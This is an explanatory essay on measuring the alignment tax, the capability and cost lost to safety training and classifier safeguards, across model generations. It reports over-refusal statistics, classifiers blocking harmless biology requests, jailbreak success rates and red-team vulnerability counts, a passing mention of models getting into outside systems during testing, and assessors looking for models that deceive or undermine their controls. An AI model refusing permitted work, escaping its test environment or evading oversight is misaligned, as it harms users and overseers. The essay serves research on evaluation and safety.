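Measuring the tax in months rather than points largely cancels out the effect of a ceiling, because the ceiling reduces both the tax and the monthly gain. If ability rises by 0.25 a month, a loss of 0.5 equals two months of progress whether the model scores 50% or 95%.

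### Buying back the loss with compute

Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* suggests measuring how much more computing an aligned model needs to match the unaligned one when answering questions. One way to use the extra computing is best-of-n, in which the model attempts a task n times and keeps the best attempt. A model that needs best-of-2 on every task uses twice the computing, a tax of 100%.

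Leike's other example was a model that needs best-of-4 on 10% of its tasks. He multiplied 4 by 10% and got a tax of 40%. As a reader pointed out, this counts the first attempt as an extra cost, although the model would have made it anyway. The other 90% of tasks still take one attempt each, so the total is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3

times the original computing, a tax of 30%. In general, using best-of-n on a share f of tasks costs f(n − 1) extra.

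Measuring the tax in compute helps estimate what a customer would have to pay to recover the lost performance. But the estimate depends on how the customer uses the compute. Suppose that, for the two generations in the table above, all tasks are equally hard, attempts are independent, and the customer can recognise a correct answer.

If the customer picks tasks for a second attempt without first checking the answers, a second attempt on a share f of them raises the score by f × Y(1 − Y). Making up the whole tax therefore takes

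f = T / (Y(1 − Y)),

or about 20% more computing for the first generation and 35% for the second. If the customer checks each answer first and retries only failed tasks, the extra computing is T / Y, which is 11% for the first generation and 2% for the second. The tax rises with one procedure and falls with the other.

Real attempts are not independent, because a model that fails a problem once is more likely to fail it again. Extra attempts also help little when a model refuses a request every time. Some losses therefore take a lot of compute to recover, and others may be impossible to recover.

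The percentage a developer can afford also depends on the work. Leike considered using AI to do the alignment research for each new model. If that research would cost 1% of the model's development budget before any tax, a 1,000% tax would raise it only to 11%. A company selling answers to the public could hardly survive the same tax.

### Classifiers that run beside the model

A capability score can miss some drawbacks of safety measures. Many developers protect their models with classifiers, separate AI systems that read conversations and block dangerous requests or answers. Classifiers don't change the main model's weights, so its mathematics score can stay the same. But the developer has to pay for the computing they use, and they sometimes block harmless requests.

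Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described Anthropic's first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, called a constitution, and had a model generate examples from it. They then trained one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. Their prototype was hard to break but refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service.

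An improved version, aimed at chemical weapons, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. It refused an additional 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports much lower figures for the version that followed in 2026, with roughly 1% more computing and a refusal rate of 0.05%. The new system first applies a probe, a simple formula that checks for signs of danger in the numbers the main model has already computed. The probe adds almost no computing and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which evaluates the request and the answer together.

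### Has the overhead really fallen?

The fall from 23.7% to 1% is hard to interpret because the percentages refer to different models. Sharma and colleagues divided the estimated price of running the classifiers by the price of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's 1% is for Claude Opus 4, a more expensive model. If a classifier costs 24 cents for a conversation that costs $1, the overhead is 24%. If the same conversation costs $5 on another model, the overhead falls below 5% even though the classifier hasn't improved.

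A better comparison comes from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, who measured each system's computing against their own implementation of the older design. They also paid people to attack each system and counted serious vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions:

| System | Computing, relative to the older design | Serious vulnerabilities per million attack queries | Real traffic refused |
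|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system used 3.5% as much computing as the older design. If the older design added 23.7% to the computing a particular model needs, the final one would add about 0.8% to the same model. Most of the reported fall is therefore probably real and not the result of dividing by the computing of a larger model.

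The fall also doesn't seem to come from accepting weaker protection. The attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 queries against the final system and five in 569,000 against the system before it. At the earlier system's rate, we would expect one or two in 198,000 queries. These counts are too small to show that the final system is more robust than its predecessor, but they give no sign that it is less robust.

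Besides improving the classifiers' design, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues switched to newer base models for them and ran them more efficiently. These updates alone cut one classifier's cost to a third. The developer does save money, but the saving comes partly from general progress in AI. If the same progress makes the main model cheaper to run, the percentage overhead will fall by less than the classifiers' own cost.

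In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues made the comparison on a single guarded model. They estimated that a separate classifier would add about 25% to the computation. Retraining only the last layer of a copy of the main model, and reusing the rest of the main model's computation, gave similar detection while adding about 4%. A probe that added about 0.1% performed at least as well as a separate classifier that added 2%.

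These overhead figures are partly illustrative, because Anthropic keeps its models' architecture confidential. The researchers also didn't let attackers adapt to the new detectors, which might be easier to fool than they appeared in the test. Still, the main model was fixed, so the overhead can't have fallen because the denominator grew. This is good evidence that better methods can reduce the overhead.

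The evidence for fewer refusals is weaker. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but 0.38% is the increase in the share of conversations refused, and 0.05% is a share of individual queries. In the table, which uses queries throughout, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. Between the last two systems they rose from 0.036% to 0.050% while computing fell by a factor of eight, so someone who counted only computing would have missed the increase.

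### Refused requests and delay

Even if each classifier needs less compute and becomes more accurate, the total alignment tax can rise when a developer uses classifiers to block more requests. Anthropic's classifiers had long covered a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it extended them to most requests about biology and chemistry, to cybersecurity, and to attempts to copy the model's abilities. The classifiers triggered a fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions.

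Averaging over all requests makes this loss look small. Suppose 5% of requests go to a model that scores 20 points lower on them. The average loss is 1 point, but a biologist whose requests all go to the weaker model loses the full 20.

Benchmarks can miss the loss or exaggerate it, depending on their subject. A mathematics test that never triggers the classifiers will show no tax from them. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* gives a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, so testers would have been recording Opus 4.8's score as Fable 5's.

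Anthropic could have reduced the number of wrongful blocks by holding Fable 5 back until its classifiers were more precise, but this would have delayed general access by weeks or months, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It instead released the model with almost all biology questions blocked, so that people could use it for other work. If the alignment tax is measured only by time to release, this choice lowered it, even though it made the model much less useful to biologists.

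Anthropic's August update left the main model unchanged but retrained the biology classifier on a more detailed constitution. In Anthropic's tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests and professional research with dangerous uses.

The tax therefore fell for patients asking about laboratory results and for students, but much less for professional researchers. Fable 5 still passed work on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. That model was by then Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, so users probably lost less from each remaining fallback. Counting fallbacks doesn't measure that improvement.

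Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports similar figures for Fable 5.1, released in September, with 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users. The 85% may largely be the August improvement again, so adding the two could count the same gain twice. Refusals had affected Anthropic's business by then. Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

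## An experiment to measure the tax across generations

None of the studies described so far measured the tax in two successive generations at the same level of safety, with everything else held fixed. A developer that has kept the base models and safety recipes from both generations could do this by training six models.

### Six models for two generations

The developer starts with two saved base models and two safety recipes, one of each from the old generation and one from the new. The study then has six steps:

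1. Before any training, choose the tests, the required level of safety and the smallest change worth reporting.
2. Give each base its instruction and reasoning training without any safety examples. The scores of these two models are U for the old base and U for the new one.
3. Repeat that training on each base with the old safety recipe added, and again with the new one. This produces four safety-trained models.
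4. Adjust the amount of safety training until all four reach the same measured safety.
5. Give all six models the same capability questions and the same inference compute.
6. Subtract each safety-trained model's score from the U of its own base. The results are four taxes.

In step 2, the developer should leave out the safety examples without replacing them with other data. One model without safety training can then serve as the comparison for both recipes on the same base. If the developer replaced the examples, each recipe would need its own comparison model, because the recipes may contain different amounts of data.

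Instruction and reasoning training also change between generations. The simplest choice is to treat them as part of the base, so that "new base" means the new pretrained model with the new generation's instruction and reasoning training. Separating the effects of pretraining from those of this later training would take 12 models instead of six.

Step 4 is hard to do exactly, so the developer can train a few versions of each safety-trained model with more or less safety data and interpolate. Suppose the target is 95% safe answers. With the old recipe on the new base, a version with less safety data reaches 93% with a tax of 7 points, and one with more reaches 97% with a tax of 11. A straight line between them gives a tax of 9 points at 95%. The versions' safety levels should be close to the target, because the tax can rise suddenly as safety increases. If a recipe can't reach 95% on one of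 the bases, the developer should report that instead of a tax at a lower safety level.

Equal inference compute means that each model gets the same token limit and the same number of attempts. A safety-trained model may use some of its tokens to reason about whether to comply. The developer should therefore also report how many tokens each model used, since a model that needs twice as many tokens to reach the same score is less useful.

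The measurement itself is also worth testing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method for finding changes in a model's behaviour. The method includes a null test, in which researchers compare two samples from the same model. If the procedure finds a tax when comparing a model with itself, the procedure is faulty. The method also uses equivalence bounds, which are limits within which a difference counts as no difference. If a developer set these at −1 and 1 point, it could report that the tax stayed the same only if the whole margin of error for the change fell between them.

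### Separating the recipe from the base

Suppose the four taxes, in points, are:

| | Old base | New base |
|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 6 | 9 |
| New recipe | 3 | 5 |

The company released the old base with the old recipe and the new base with the new recipe, and the tax fell from 6 points to 5 between them. The new base was harder to make safe, but the better recipe slightly more than made up for it. If the company had measured only the two released models, it might have concluded that little had changed.

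To see this, change the base first. With the old recipe, moving to the new base raises the tax from 6 to 9, and switching to the new recipe then lowers it from 9 to 5:

5 − 6 = (9 − 6) + (5 − 9) = 3 − 4 = −1.

The base adds 3 points and the recipe saves 4. But we could also change the recipe first. On the old base, the new recipe lowers the tax from 6 to 3, and moving to the new base then raises it from 3 to 5:

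5 − 6 = (3 − 6) + (5 − 3) = −3 + 2 = −1.

Now the recipe saves 3 points and the base adds 2. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because the new recipe saves 4 points on the new base and only 3 on the old one. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning the effect of one change depends on the other. If the recipe had saved the same number of points on both bases, the order would not matter.

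Averaging the two orders gives 3.5 points saved by the recipe and 2.5 added by the base. This is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't correspond to any choice the company faced. A developer who wants to know how much the new recipe helped the model it released should use the 4 points saved on the new base, because the released model has that base. A developer who wants to know whether bases are getting harder to make safe should report both increases from the new base, 3 points with the old recipe and 2 with the new one. Here the new base is harder to make safe with either recipe.

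The interaction also depends on the unit. The new recipe reduced the old recipe's tax by more points on the new base than on the old base, but by a smaller percentage (44% compared with 50%).

The split matters for predicting the next generation's tax. If another new base adds 3 points and the recipe stays the same, the tax will rise from 5 to 8, even though the two releases so far suggested a slow decline.

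As with OpenAI's controlled pair, we can find the effect of the recipe without knowing U, because both models on the new base have the same U. To find the effect of the base, we need U for both generations, so it is harder to measure precisely.

### How many questions the test needs

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that someone could have asked, so a score would change somewhat with a different sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formulas. For a model that answers a fraction p of n questions correctly, the standard error is

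√(p(1 − p) / n).

With 1,000 questions and a score near 80%, the standard error of a single score is 1.26 points. A tax is the difference between two scores, so its standard error is √2 times as large, about 1.8 points. A change in the tax involves four scores, so its standard error is twice that of a single score, about 2.5 points.

The true change in the example is −1 point. Even if the experiment found exactly that, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −6 to 4, so the developer couldn't tell whether the tax had fallen.

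How many questions would be enough? A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of finding a change when there is none. The number of questions for each model is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.01² ≈ 50,000.

The programming test HumanEval has 164 questions, and the mathematics test MATH has 5,000. A model can also give different answers to the same question, which makes scores on small tests vary more between runs. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points when the same models repeatedly took the same tests. Scores varied most on AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions.

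The separate effects of the recipe and the base are easier to detect than their sum, because they partly cancel and each is larger than the total. By the same formula, detecting the recipe's 4-point reduction in the tax on the new base takes about 1,600 questions per model, and detecting the base's 3-point effect takes about 5,600. A study too small to show whether the total tax fell could therefore still detect the separate effects behind the change.

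### Asking every model the same questions

The calculation above assumes that each model gets its own random set of questions. The developer can do better by giving all the models the same questions and comparing their answers one question at a time.

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly without safety training and 770 with it. If the two versions answered different sets of questions, the measured tax would be 3 points, plus or minus 3.6, so the true tax might be zero. Now suppose they answered the same questions, and the safety-trained version failed 60 that the other got right and got right 30 that the other failed. Both versions had the same result on the remaining 910 questions, so those questions add almost no noise to the difference. The margin of error shrinks to 1.9 points, and the tax is clearly above zero.

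*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models. For many tests, the variance of the paired difference was about the same as the variance of one model's score. Without pairing, it would be twice as large. Pairing therefore halves the number of questions needed, from 50,000 to about 25,000 in the example.

Having each model answer every question several times also helps. Wang distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise in a model's answers, and finds that the answer noise is usually larger in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, pairing lowers the smallest significant difference between two models from 11 points to 8, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

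The gain can be greater for closely related models, which tend to do badly on the same questions. In one of Wang's examples, two models trained from the same checkpoint took a software engineering test, and the noise from the answers was about six times the noise from the questions. Wang calculates that averaging 36 answers per question would cut the standard error to about a quarter. If the models in our experiment behaved the same way, about 1,400 questions would be enough, instead of 25,000. Each model would have to generate about 50,000 answers, so this would save good questions, which are scarce, but not computing.

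If the developer counts 36 answers to one question as 36 separate questions, the result will look far more precise than it is. The same applies to several questions about one passage. Miller found that allowing for this grouping tripled the standard error on one reading test. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, makes this correction and calculates how many questions a comparison needs. It also adjusts for testing many differences at once, since a developer who checks a dozen benchmarks will probably find an apparent change on one of them by chance.

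### Repeating the training

Adding more questions can't remove the differences between training runs. If a developer trains the same model twice, changing only the order of the data and the random starting values, the two versions will get different scores.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) spent several weeks comparing ways to train models to reason in Greek for *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. The scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a range of 7.7 points, which was larger than any effect they had been trying to explain. In the run that scored 68.7%, the model left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, so part of the drop came from failing to follow the format.

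Other experiments show smaller differences between runs. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), in which AI agents trained a small Qwen model, reports standard deviations of mostly 1 to 3 points, with a maximum of 6.9 on programming. In *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), the average score over a dozen tests had a standard deviation across repeated runs of 0.13 points at 8 billion parameters and 1.33 at 70 billion, though the 70-billion estimate comes from just three runs.

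Let σ be the standard deviation between training runs and r the number of runs for each of the four models that enter a change in the tax. Without pairing, the standard error of the change is

2 √(p(1 − p)/n + σ²/r).

Only the first term shrinks as the developer adds questions. With 50,000 questions, three runs of each model and a σ of 1.33, the standard error is still 1.6 points. Even with unlimited questions, the developer would need about 31σ²/Δ² runs of each model to detect a change of Δ points:

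| Training | Standard deviation (points) | Runs for a 1-point change | Runs for a 3-point change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.13 | 1 | 1 |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion parameters | 1.33 | 56 | 7 |
| Greek reasoning | 4.4 | 608 | 68 |

At large model sizes, the experiment is unlikely to confirm a fall in the tax from 6 points to 5. It is better suited to larger changes, which are plausible because the choice of recipe has changed the tax by 9 points or more on a single starting model. Averaging over many tests reduces the variation in results, which is probably one reason the smaller Tülu 3 model varied so little.

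*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) recommends a similar rule for experiments on training data, crediting the data with an improvement only if it exceeds the variation between seeds. When repeated runs are too expensive, *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests estimating the noise from the last few checkpoints of a single run. This needs almost no extra compute, but neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training, so it probably misses some of the variation between separate runs.

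The developer also has to use the same rule for every model when choosing which run to report. Lambert and colleagues released the best of their training runs at each size, which is sensible for a product. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that run scored 0.2 points above the average of the five. This choice may partly explain the small negative tax in their comparison, since they had only one run without safety data. A fair comparison would use the average of all runs with safety data and the average of all runs without it.

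Repeating the post-training still leaves one base model per generation. If the new base adds 3 points, we won't know whether that is typical of newer bases or peculiar to this one. Finding out would require data from more generations or more companies.

### What the runs would cost

Lambert and colleagues report that the first stage of post-training their 8-billion-parameter model took six hours on 32 graphics processors, or 192 processor-hours. Training each of the four safety-trained models at three strengths, plus the two models without safety training, and repeating everything three times would take 42 runs and about 8,100 processor-hours. That is less than half of what Tice and colleagues used to pretrain a single model of similar size. For the 70-billion-parameter model, one run took 3,200 processor-hours, so the full set would take about 134,000.

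These figures leave out preference training and reinforcement learning. For a leading company's largest model, reasoning training may be very expensive, and running it 42 times isn't feasible. But if the company kept last year's results, it would need to train only two more models on the new base, one without safety training and one with last year's recipe. It may well have trained something like the second already, as a starting point for developing the new recipe.

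### Recipes tuned to one base

A recipe usually works best on the model its developers built it for. The company may have spent months tuning the old recipe to the old base, but the experiment applies it to the new base unchanged, so some of the apparent 3-point effect of the base could be poor tuning. If a week of tuning would have cut the old recipe's tax on the new base from 9 points to 7, the new base adds only 1 point and the new recipe removes only 2.

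Even the learning rate may have to change. Lambert and colleagues trained a smaller and a larger model on the same data, but after a search they chose a learning rate for the larger model that was less than half the smaller model's. The fairest solution is to give every combination of recipe and base the same small number of tuning runs, such as five, and to choose the settings using questions that aren't in the final test.

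The developer also has to decide whether "the same recipe" means the same files or the same procedure. The training data for the second stage of Tülu 3 includes the model's own answers. Using the old files on a new base would teach the new model to imitate or avoid answers it might never have written, which can reduce reasoning ability. Repeating the procedure with the new base's own answers is the better default because it is closer to what a developer would do.

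### Keeping a model without safety training

A leading developer running the experiment would make a very capable model that may help anyone with anything. Someone who stole it would have a dangerous tool without having to remove any safeguards.

This is a serious reason for care, but companies already keep helpful-only models for testing dangerous abilities. The experiment therefore adds to a risk they have already accepted. A model that never saw safety examples may also be somewhat less dangerous than one trained to comply with harmful requests. The company can keep the model on its most secure servers, use it only for the planned tests, delete it afterwards and publish only the scores.

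In 2026 several companies' models got into outside systems during testing, and a model without safety training might do so more readily. The developer should therefore run the agent tests without an internet connection, using the same setup for all six models to keep the conditions equal.

The added risk is low for small open models. Lambert and colleagues published their 8-billion-parameter model trained without safety data, and anyone could have made something similar from the public base model.

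### Who could run it

Academic groups could start with open models such as Tülu 3, whose release includes the data, the training code and a copy of the model after each stage of post-training. Lambert and colleagues also trained four bases on the same first-stage data, and their scores on the MATH test ranged from 31.5% for the smaller Llama model to 56.4% for a Qwen model with extra mathematics in its pretraining. These results form one row of the crossed table, except that only one of the four bases has a matching version trained without safety data.

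OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, from the same institute, would be a better choice for studying generations, since both come in 7- and 32-billion-parameter sizes and their post-training recipes differ. A team could run all six combinations at both sizes and see whether the same pattern appears. The results might not apply to much larger commercial models with different safety training.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has done something close to part of the experiment on commercial models. The team started with versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, and used Gemini's usual mixture of data for supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers. It then compared these models with the production versions, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

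The tests covered difficult choices in alignment dilemmas, unsafe answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless ones, and cheating on a programming task. The team also ran automated checks of the models' responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The two versions of each model were very similar on all of these. The team concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, though they don't claim this for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini.

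The rerun shows that a research team inside a large company can repeat a stage of post-training on leading models. It also suggests an experiment for Gemini that needs less compute, in which the team would leave the safety examples out of the fine-tuning mixture and skip the later stages. But the team did not train a version without safety data or report capability scores, so we can't calculate a tax. Fine-tuning alone also wouldn't give the tax for the finished model, because later reasoning training could restore some of the lost ability or increase the loss.

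### Outside assessors

A company has an interest in the answer, so its own measurement would be more convincing if outsiders checked it. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently outsiders mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before release. With only that version, they can measure Y but not U. OpenAI has given outside groups earlier checkpoints since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*, but an early checkpoint also lacks other training.

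In late 2026 a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, gained employee-like access to Anthropic, which announced the arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because details such as compute and training information are commercially sensitive. METR can see such information and publish its conclusions. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic has no veto but can require METR to remove certain kinds of information, including details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified. A tax and its margin of error would reveal nothing about architecture, so this rule shouldn't prevent METR from publishing them.

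OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes sending six people to OpenAI for four months to study models throughout training. They will look for models trying to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Neither assignment includes measuring the alignment tax, but Transluce's review is relevant to whether OpenAI's safety scores are good enough to use for matching two models.

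Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilots but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. By December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, possibly too much for a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies to be independent, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

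These objections matter less for a measurement than for a general judgement about whether a company is safe. The company would train the models, since an assessor has neither the computers nor the staff. The assessor would check the training records, choose the questions and keep them secret, and grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Other people could then repeat the grading. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, made a similar point about METR's work. She said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

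One assessor working at several companies could also apply the same safety standard to all of them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already given one assessor, METR, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

### Cheaper substitutes

A developer that can't afford all six models can still learn something. The options below run from the most informative about the released models' tax to the least:

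| Comparison | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Each generation's model with and without its own safety training | Whether the tax fell, but not why |
| All six models at a smaller size | Why the tax changed at that size |
| Models with and without safety data in one stage of training | The tax from that stage, before any later training |
| Two safety recipes on one base | Which recipe has the lower tax, but not how large either tax is |
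| The released model and a helpful-only version | The tax mixed with the side effects of training a model to comply |
| The released model and its raw base | The combined effect of all post-training |
| The released model and its predecessor | Whether customers got a better model |

The top two options are close. The first measures the right models, while the second explains the change but requires assuming that large models behave like small ones. A developer who mainly wants to improve its recipe should choose the second.

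The comparison with a helpful-only version is probably the easiest place for a large company to start, because the model already exists and the company would only have to run ordinary programming and mathematics tests on it. This would give a rough estimate of the tax for one generation, but little evidence of a trend.

### What to publish with each release

The most useful single addition to a release announcement would be the score of the same model without safety training. With a second score, for last year's safety recipe on the new base, readers could also separate the effect of the recipe from that of the base. To let others interpret these scores, the developer should publish:

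- the capability scores of the released model and of both comparison models, with the number of questions and the standard errors
- the safety scores of all three on last year's tests and on fresh attacks, along with how often they refuse harmless requests
- what the developer left out to make the model without safety training, and whether other data took its place
- how many times the developer trained each model, how much the scores varied, and how it chose the run it released
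- the limits on writing and the number of attempts in each test
- whether the pretraining or mid-training text included material meant to make the model safer
- the losses from filters and from passing requests to a weaker model, separately from the losses due to training.

The list doesn't require a company to reveal its architecture, its computing budget or the training data itself. If the company considers even a description of the missing data too sensitive, an embedded assessor could inspect the data and confirm that nothing else differed between the models.
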